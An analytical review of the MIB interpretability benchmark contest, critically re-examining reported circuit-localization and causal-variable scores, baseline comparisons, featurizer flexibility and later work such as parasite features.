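Arad and colleagues wrote that all submissions achieved "better or comparable scores to even the strongest baselines". For each metric, their tables give 21 scores across the five methods. Nine of the CPR scores beat the best baseline they list, and one ties with it. Five of the CMD scores beat it, and four tie. Some of the remaining scores are close enough to call "comparable", but those for IPE on Qwen-2.5, the Technion entry on MCQA with Llama-3.1 and the parallel ensemble on MCQA are not.

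### Baselines from a different test set

The baseline scores in the findings report apparently come from the public test set and the entries' scores from the private one, although the captions label all of them as private. Mondorf and colleagues list scores for EAP-IG-inputs on both sets. On the three shared pairs, its CPR was 1.85, 1.63 and 1.16 on the public test set and 1.89, 1.73 and 1.15 on the private one. The findings report has the public figures. The organizers' baseline rows also match the main tables of *MIB*, for which Mueller and colleagues used the public test set. The private results are in an appendix to that paper.

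The shift is small, but many of the leads were small too. On the private test, the Technion entry ties with EAP-IG-inputs for GPT-2 on IOI and falls behind it on both Qwen-2.5 pairs. The sequential ensemble drops just below EAP-IG-inputs for Qwen-2.5 on IOI (1.71 against 1.73), and the average gain of 0.16 that the Munich team reports for this ensemble comes almost entirely from GPT-2. The parallel ensemble has the same average as EAP-IG-inputs, 1.59.

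The hybrid stays ahead of EAP-IG-inputs on all three pairs, with an average CPR of 1.83. It is less clear whether it beats exact patching on GPT-2, because the hybrid's score of 2.43 is from the private test and exact patching's 2.30 is from the public one. Mondorf and colleagues measured 2.23 for the hybrid on the public test, which would put it behind exact patching.

For CMD, the same team reports that its hybrid has the lowest average on the private leaderboard, 0.03. But the team's table lists EAP-IG-inputs at 0.02, 0.01 and 0.05 on the three pairs, which also average 0.03. Those figures match the private row for EAP-IG-activations in the benchmark's appendix, so the team may have copied the wrong row. Either way, a baseline matched the hybrid on average and beat it on both IOI pairs. That baseline also ties with the Technion entry on GPT-2, so the entry no longer leads there.

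### Reruns of the baseline

The two teams that reran the benchmark's code had trouble reproducing its baselines. Nikankin and colleagues tested their selection methods against ordinary greedy selection, using EAP-IG scores for both. These are their CPR results on the public test, beside the CPR that MIB published for EAP-IG-inputs:

| Pair | Published | Rerun with greedy selection | Technion method |
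|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 1.85 | 2.49 | 2.51 |
| Qwen-2.5, IOI | 1.63 | 2.27 | 2.51 |
| Gemma-2, IOI | 3.20 | 5.62 | 5.45 |
| Qwen-2.5, MCQA | 1.16 | 1.06 | 1.09 |
| Gemma-2, MCQA | 1.64 | 1.88 | 1.91 |
| Gemma-2, ARC (Easy) | 1.53 | 1.91 | 1.89 |

For GPT-2 on IOI, the team's method scored 2.51, only 0.02 more than the team's own greedy baseline. That baseline scored 2.49, well above the published figure of 1.85, so most of the method's apparent improvement over the published figure was also achieved by greedy selection. The clearest gain over the greedy baseline was for Qwen-2.5 on IOI, where CPR rose by 0.24. Greedy selection did better on two of the six model-task pairs.

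The case for the new method is even weaker on CMD. The new method beat greedy selection on four of the six pairs, by 0.0004 to 0.0026, but lost by 0.0102 for Gemma-2 on IOI. Greedy selection had a slightly better average over the six pairs (0.075 against 0.077).

The Technion paper does not explain why its baseline scores so high. The difference between the two test sets is probably not the cause, since EAP-IG-inputs moved only from 1.85 to 1.89 between them. Yet the Technion entry scored 2.51 in the team's own public test and 1.89 in the organizers' private one. This suggests that the team's evaluation code or settings differed from the leaderboard's. Mondorf and colleagues also urged caution about their public scores because they could not reproduce the baselines precisely.

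A baseline is most useful when the same team runs it and the new method with the same code. By that standard, the Technion entry shows a modest gain in CPR on some pairs and no gain in average CMD. The hybrid's gain in CPR is larger, but it comes from the leaderboard, and the Munich team published no rerun of EAP-IG-inputs to compare it with.

### Noise and missing results

The findings report gives no error bars, so it is hard to tell small differences from chance. The problem is worst for MCQA, where each test set has fifty questions. The parallel and sequential ensembles both scored 0.99 on the public questions, but 0.79 and 1.16 respectively on the private ones. Differences in code may explain some of this, but the changes are several times larger than the hybrid's 0.04 lead over EAP-IG-inputs on the private questions. The organizers could have estimated this uncertainty by resampling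 the test questions, without computing any new circuits.

Resampling the training data would instead test whether a method finds the same circuit twice. Méloux and colleagues did this with 100 resamples each for GPT-2 small and two versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. They used the EAP family on IOI, subject–verb agreement and a task of completing a span of years. On average, two circuits shared 56% of the edges found in either one. At that overlap, two circuits of 20 edges each would share about 14. The overlap was higher when they drew a new dataset from the same generator (79%) or rephrased the prompts (80%). The Llama models gave less stable results than GPT-2.

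Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report this overlap along with the usual scores. They suggest 0.8 as a provisional minimum for calling a circuit stable, and stress that the field has not yet agreed on a threshold. They did not run MIB, and many of their circuits are tiny, with as few as 3 edges. Because MIB gives the smallest circuits so little weight, a method could have a steady CPR even if those circuits changed with every sample.

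The CPR table is also missing 34 of the 55 contest scores that five methods on eleven pairs would give. No entry has a score for Llama-3.1 on either ARC task. None has a score on the small model with a known circuit, so we can't tell from the contest whether the new methods recover the right edges more often. The CMD table also misplaces IPE's score of 0.54. The score appears under arithmetic with Llama-3.1, a pair the Milan team did not attempt, but Brunello and colleagues list it for Qwen-2.5 on MCQA.

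### The organizers' conclusions on metrics and compute

Arad and colleagues found no clear winner and concluded that the best method seems to depend on the metric. They credited the hybrid ensemble with the strongest CPR and the Technion entry with especially strong CMD. The hybrid did have the strongest CPR on the three pairs it covered, but the claim about the Technion entry is doubtful. Its mean CMD across its nine pairs is 0.08, compared with 0.05 for EAP-IG-inputs and 0.04 for EAP-IG-activations. Without Llama-3.1 on MCQA, all three means are about 0.03.

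Two of the Technion entry's co-authors were also organizers, so the organizers were partly judging their own work. The published scores show no sign that the entry received special treatment on the leaderboard, but the organizers praised its CMD more strongly than the scores support.

The ranking depends on the model as well as the metric. IPE is close to the top for GPT-2 on IOI by either metric but last for Qwen-2.5 on the same task, so a team that entered only the GPT-2 pair would have looked very successful. The organizers suggested comparing the methods on finer-grained sets of examples to learn when and why each one works.

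They did not measure compute but recommended that someone do so. The differences are probably large. The hybrid needs edge pruning on top of three EAP-type methods, and when Gu and colleagues timed methods on GPT-2, pruning with a similar head start took almost 400 times as long as EAP. Bootstrapping with ten resamples means scoring the edges ten times. Whether a higher CPR is worth the extra computation depends on the size of the model and on what the circuit is for.

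Arad and colleagues cautioned against taking the empty cells as a sign that a method needs a lot of computation, since a team may have lacked memory or access to processors before the deadline. But the Technion and Milan teams did say that computational demands limited them.

### Results since the contest

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* fills in some of the missing results for Llama-3.1. The 2026 paper tests RelP, a gradient method that treats the attention patterns, the normalization and part of each MLP as constants. This removes the need to average gradients over several steps. The researchers averaged three runs with different random seeds and compared the CMD with MIB's published baselines:

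| Method | IOI | Arithmetic | MCQA | ARC (Easy) | ARC (Challenge) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

RelP has the best score on ARC (Challenge), ties for the best on IOI and arithmetic, and is far ahead of the Technion entry's 0.45 on MCQA. But its average is no better than plain EAP's, and the researchers reported only the best of several RelP variants. Several methods are within 0.01 of a perfect score on IOI and arithmetic, so those tasks no longer separate good methods on this metric.

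JuntaLearner, the method in *Slaying the Hydra*, addresses a weakness of scoring components one at a time. On IOI, GPT-2 has backup heads that take over when the main name-copying heads stop working. Patching only the main heads therefore makes them appear less important than the backups, with effects of 0.14 and 0.74. Holding later components at their normal values reverses the order, with effects of 1.16 for the main heads and 0.60 for the backups. JuntaLearner learns which components to patch together, starting with large sets and moving to smaller ones.

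JuntaLearner's win over MAttr on CMD is weak evidence of progress since the contest. Its average CMD over the twelve pairs works out to about 0.24, far worse than the average for EAP-IG-inputs in MIB's published tables. The JuntaLearner paper's main experiments rank whole attention heads. If its MIB test did the same, that may explain the gap, because circuits made of whole components have generally done poorly on CMD.

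*Slaying the Hydra* also proposes measures that CPR and CMD lack. "Kill" is how much of the model's performance is lost when the circuit itself is patched. "Net" subtracts the average damage that the same patch does to other tasks, so a circuit of general-purpose components scores badly. The circuit recognition score summarizes any of these measures on a logarithmic scale of circuit size, which gives small circuits much more weight than MIB does.

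Another gap is that MIB averages over all test questions, so a circuit can match the model's average preference for the right answer without reproducing its mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) applies MIB's metrics to EAP-IG circuits separately for the questions the model gets right and those it gets wrong. On the public test for ARC (Easy), Gemma-2 got 261 of 1,188 questions (22%) wrong, and Llama-3.1 got 91 wrong.

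## The entries that located causal variables

A circuit shows which parts of a model matter for a task, but not what information they carry. In MIB's causal variable track, the researcher guesses at that information by writing down a simple procedure for the task, with named intermediate variables, and then looks for where the language model stores one of them. Both entries in this track extend DAS, the strongest baseline.

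### Swapping one variable

The written procedure is called a causal model. For two-digit addition, Mueller and colleagues proposed the method children learn at school, which adds the ones digits, sets a carry variable to 1 if the sum is 10 or more, and then adds the carry to the tens digits.

In their example, the base problem is 17 + 25, where the carry is 1, and the counterfactual problem is 30 + 47, where the carry is 0. An interchange intervention runs the causal model on 17 + 25 but uses the carry from 30 + 47, which changes the answer from 42 to 32. The researcher then does the same to the language model, copying only the features that supposedly hold the carry from the 30 + 47 run into the 17 + 25 run. An answer of 32 would support the hypothesis that those features hold the carry. An answer of 42 would mean that the swap had no effect, and 77 would mean that it had copied the whole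 second problem.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such pairs on which the language model and the causal model give the same answer. Pairs on which the language model makes mistakes without any intervention don't count.

The choice of pairs affects what a score means. For the carry, half the pairs are random. The other half keep the tens digits fixed while the carry changes, as with 17 + 75 and 11 + 71. A swap that did nothing would be right on about half of the random pairs and none of the others, or about 25% overall. DAS averaged 54% on Llama-3.1 and 31% on Gemma-2. Mueller and colleagues regarded the Gemma-2 score as chance level.

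For MCQA, the causal model has one variable for the position of the correct answer and another for its letter. Suppose the base question has options A to D with the fourth correct, and the counterfactual question has options W to Z with the second correct. Swapping in the counterfactual's position should produce B, and swapping in its letter should produce X. The outputs differ, so the test checks whether a method can distinguish the two variables.

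RAVEL is a similar task that uses facts about cities. Swapping the continent should change the model's answer about the continent but not about the language. Half the base prompts are about the swapped attribute and half are about another one, so a swap that did nothing would score about 50%.

### How DAS learns its rotation

A variable need not sit in particular entries of the hidden vector. It may be spread over many of them, as a direction in the space. DAS looks for such directions by learning an orthogonal matrix $R$, which rotates the vector without stretching it. If $h_b$ and $h_c$ are the hidden vectors for the base and counterfactual inputs, the patched vector is

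$$h' = R^\top\left[(1-m)\odot R h_b + m \odot R h_c\right].$$

Here $m$ is 1 for the few rotated coordinates that should hold the variable and 0 for the rest, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The formula rotates both vectors, swaps the chosen coordinates, and rotates the result back.

The language model then finishes its computation from $h'$. Training adjusts $R$ to make the causal model's answer $y$ as likely as possible, by minimizing $-\log p(y \mid h')$ over many pairs, while the language model's weights stay fixed. DAS therefore trains on the same answers that the benchmark uses for scoring, whereas sparse autoencoders learn their features without using the causal model.

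Mueller and colleagues trained a separate alignment at each layer and at a few word positions. They kept the best position in each layer, then reported the average score across layers and the score of the best layer.

### The two new featurizers

Lea Hirlimann and colleagues from the Munich circuit team added non-linear functions to DAS. The workshop's proceedings, ACL's *The 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop* (2025), contain papers from the three circuit teams but none from this one, so the details come from the organizers' summary. According to Arad and colleagues, the non-linear featurizer adds a small MLP at the stage where DAS mixes the two sets of features:

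$$\mathbf{h} = \mathrm{GeLU}(W_u \mathbf{x}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \tanh(W_d \mathbf{h}).$$

The learned matrix $W_u$ maps the features $\mathbf{x}$ to a larger vector. The smooth function GeLU then leaves large positive values almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. A second learned matrix, $W_d$, maps the result back to the original size, and tanh squeezes every entry into the range from −1 to 1. The MLP can combine features in ways that a rotation cannot, which might help when no single direction separates the values of a variable. The simpler "orthogonal" version drops the MLP and keeps only the tanh.

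It is unclear which map the team used at test time. Arad and colleagues write that the MLP is "only applied during training". If so, the tested featurizer is probably an ordinary rotation, like those DAS learns, and the MLP only influenced which rotation training produced. The contest's rules fit this reading, since each entry needed an inverse featurizer and the MLP has no exact inverse in general (GeLU can give the same output for two different inputs). But the organizers also describe the entries as projections into new, non-linear spaces, and they don't say whether the simpler version kept its tanh during testing. Whether the entries are more flexible than DAS depends on which maps were used at test time.

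### Large gains on one task

The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses:

| Task and model | Variable | DAS | Orthogonal | Non-linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, Llama-3.1 | Continent | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| | Country | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| | Language | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| MCQA, Llama-3.1 | Answer letter | 94 (100) | – | 95 (100) |
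| | Answer position | 77 (91) | – | 81 (94) |
| MCQA, Qwen-2.5 | Answer letter | 86 (95) | 90 (98) | 89 (98) |
| | Answer position | 78 (100) | 78 (100) | 81 (100) |
| Addition, Llama-3.1 | Carry | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | – |

On RAVEL, the gains are large for all three variables, and they look larger still when measured from the 50% that a useless swap would score. For the country variable, DAS scored only 8 points above that baseline, while both new methods scored 20 points above.

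The gains range from 0 to 4 points on MCQA's small test and are zero on the carry variable. The team submitted nothing for Gemma-2, IOI or ARC, and the non-linear method has no score for addition.

Arad and colleagues reported "significant gains over DAS across tasks and models", but the table supports this only for RAVEL on one model. They also called the non-linear featurizer the best-performing method, although it never beats the simpler one on RAVEL, and each does better on some of the MCQA variables on Qwen-2.5. Their remark that the simpler method does about as well fits the scores better, so the MLP apparently contributed little.

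Tuning may explain part of the gain on RAVEL. The DAS scores in the findings report match those in the original MIB paper, and Mueller and colleagues said they had not searched thoroughly for the best settings for any baseline. Running plain DAS with the Munich team's training settings would show how much the non-linear functions added, but the organizers published no such comparison.

### Can a flexible featurizer find anything?

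A more serious doubt is whether higher accuracy means a better explanation of the model. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the featurizer can be any invertible function, one can align any algorithm perfectly with any neural network, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same hidden state at any layer.
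- At every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that produces it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption means that a hidden state identifies its input, so a powerful enough featurizer can compute the value of any variable from it. The third means that the featurizer can always find a hidden state that leads to the required answer. The featurizer can therefore implement the algorithm itself, even if the network computes its answers in an entirely different way.

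The theorem shows only that such a featurizer exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training can find one. They used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and a causal model of IOI with a single variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Their featurizer, an eight-layer invertible network, reached almost perfect accuracy even on models with random weights. The largest model began to do the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the featurizer's accuracy was near perfect throughout training. A rotation came close to perfect only on the fully trained model.

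This result matters for MIB because MIB averages scores over layers. In a smaller experiment, on a network that compares pairs of inputs, rotations did much worse in the last layer than in the earlier ones, and a non-linear featurizer removed the difference. A featurizer could thus raise its average by doing the computation itself in layers where a rotation fails. This doesn't seem to explain the RAVEL scores, because accuracy in the best layer rose about as much as the average.

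Researchers had a similar argument about probes, small classifiers trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's hidden states. A powerful probe can learn the property itself, so its success doesn't show that the model uses the property. Proposed remedies included testing how well a probe memorizes arbitrary labels and weighing its accuracy against its complexity, but Sutter and colleagues note that the field never settled on one. Interventions were supposed to avoid the problem by testing what changes the model's behaviour, but the problem returns when the featurizer is flexible.

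Arad and colleagues cite this work, accept the point, and call for more controls to make sure that an entry isolates something in the model and has not itself learned the variable. If the Munich team tested with plain rotations, the theorem, which requires featurizers of unlimited complexity, does not apply to its scores.

### Generalization as a reply

The theorem's featurizer may amount to an enormous lookup table, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as a form of extreme overfitting. When they trained on one set of names and tested on another, accuracy was low, so a featurizer that still works on new names has passed a meaningful test. MIB's private IOI test uses new names in this way, but the Munich team did not enter that task.

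Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, also look to generalization and prediction for an answer. Atticus Geiger helped develop both DAS and MIB. The three connect the problem to an old dispute in philosophy. Critics argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, almost any object implements almost any computation. The usual response was to restrict the mappings. Geiger and colleagues agree that loose restrictions can lead to too many claims about what a system represents, and they think the choice of restriction should depend on how well the resulting explanation generalizes and predicts.

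Later work showed that restricting featurizers to linear maps is not enough of a safeguard, even though the 2025 theorem does not cover such maps.

### A false carry variable

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) returned to MIB's carry variable in Llama-3.1, which rotations alone could not align. Mueller and colleagues had suggested that the model might store the carry non-linearly, or not at all, and had written that beating their baselines would "require genuine progress". Sutter, Yao and colleagues kept the rotation from DAS and added an invertible linear map on just two of the rotated coordinates. This gave high accuracy, but the alignment turned out to be spurious.

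A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a hidden vector has a coordinate $a$ that is 1 when the problem involves a carry and −1 when it does not, but nothing later in the model uses $a$. A second coordinate, $s$, is normally 0. If something pushes $s$ above 2, the model's answer rises by 10, and if something pushes it below −2, the answer falls by 10. Now take the new coordinates

$$z_1 = a + \tfrac{1}{2}s, \qquad z_2 = a,$$

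and swap only $z_1$. For 17 + 25, both coordinates are 1. For 30 + 47, $z_1$ is −1. After the swap, $z_1 = -1$ and $z_2 = 1$, so $s = 2(z_1 - z_2) = -4$ and the answer drops from 42 to 32. Swaps in the other direction raise the answer by 10, and swaps between problems with the same carry change nothing. The accuracy is perfect, although the model never uses $a$ to add. A rotation cannot do this here, because it cannot stretch the difference in $a$. Swapping one rotated coordinate moves $s$ by at most 1.

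Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. To check for one in Llama-3.1, they moved hidden states to points throughout the plane their map had found and recorded how the answers changed. Problems with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, while the answer changed by 10 in either direction along the other. For comparison, they aligned a variable that a model should use, the grammatical number of a sentence's subject, which determines the form of the verb. For this variable, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced their own outputs.

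They also removed the two-dimensional plane from the hidden state. Llama-3.1's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and removing random planes left it at 99.1% on average. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't need the plane for addition, but it isn't conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Llama-3.1 could also still have a carry variable in some other form.

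In a second test, they made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb is singular or plural, although English has no such rule. They proved that an invertible linear map can create such false links whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another steers the output. A similar theorem, with stricter conditions, covers pure rotations, which DAS uses, so DAS can create false links too.

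A map slightly more flexible than a rotation was enough to raise accuracy on the carry, yet the orthogonal entry scored 53 in the contest, against 54 for DAS. This would be expected if the map tested in the entry was a plain rotation, though the two groups trained their maps differently.

### Controls for the next entries

Removing the located features, as Sutter and colleagues did, takes little compute and could be added to any entry. Other researchers have proposed checks that need no change to the featurizer.

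One check is whether a swap leaves the model in a state it would reach on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) studies swaps that do not, and separates harmless departures from those that trigger computations the model would not otherwise perform. This check can miss a parasite feature, because the model may reach the patched state on its own from different inputs.

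*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares each method with swapping the whole hidden vector at the same location. If swapping a few directions changes the output far more than swapping the whole vector, the featurizer itself may be producing the effect. The comparison doesn't work on RAVEL, where the contest's gains were largest, because swapping the whole vector also changes the attributes that should stay the same.

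A score such as 70% also does not show whether the alignment is somewhat unreliable on all inputs or works perfectly on some and fails on others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) address this in *Bucketing the Good Apples* by finding groups of inputs within which nearly every swap works in both directions. They then train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

Li and colleagues tried the method on GPT-2 small, after training the model to compute "(A and B) or C". DAS found a place that seemed to hold the final answer, with an accuracy of about 78%. The swaps worked well among inputs where "A and B" was false. The final answer for those inputs is C, so a feature that stores only C looks like the answer. The accuracy was limited to 78% because the causal model lacked a separate variable for "A and B", and adding one led to a better model. Li and colleagues also applied the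 method to facts from RAVEL, so it could show which cities the contest's featurizers work for.

### Newer results on MIB

Another way to keep a featurizer from learning the variable is to train it without the causal model. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) does this with a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), which divides the space of hidden vectors into regions and describes each region with a few directions of its own. The causal model is used only afterwards, to learn a mask that selects the relevant features. On RAVEL, MFA beat sparse autoencoders and principal components, a standard way of finding the main directions in data, by 3 to 16 points. It also beat masks on the original neurons in five of six cases. These scores come from the validation data, so they are not directly comparable with the contest's.

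*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) used the benchmark's own evaluation code for both its new method and the published baselines, and trained 1,188 alignments across layers and word positions. In its layer-by-layer results for the multiple-choice tasks, the best position shifts from the answer's letter in early layers to the last word of the prompt in late layers, which an average can hide. Accuracy stays high through most of the network because one position or the other holds the variable.

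On RAVEL, the same method's accuracy followed that of a random subspace at every layer. A random subspace will often leave the answer unchanged, which is correct for half of RAVEL's pairs, so a middling score there can mean very little. The contest's table has no random subspace for comparison, but the Munich team's averages of 70 to 84% are too high for this weakness to explain.
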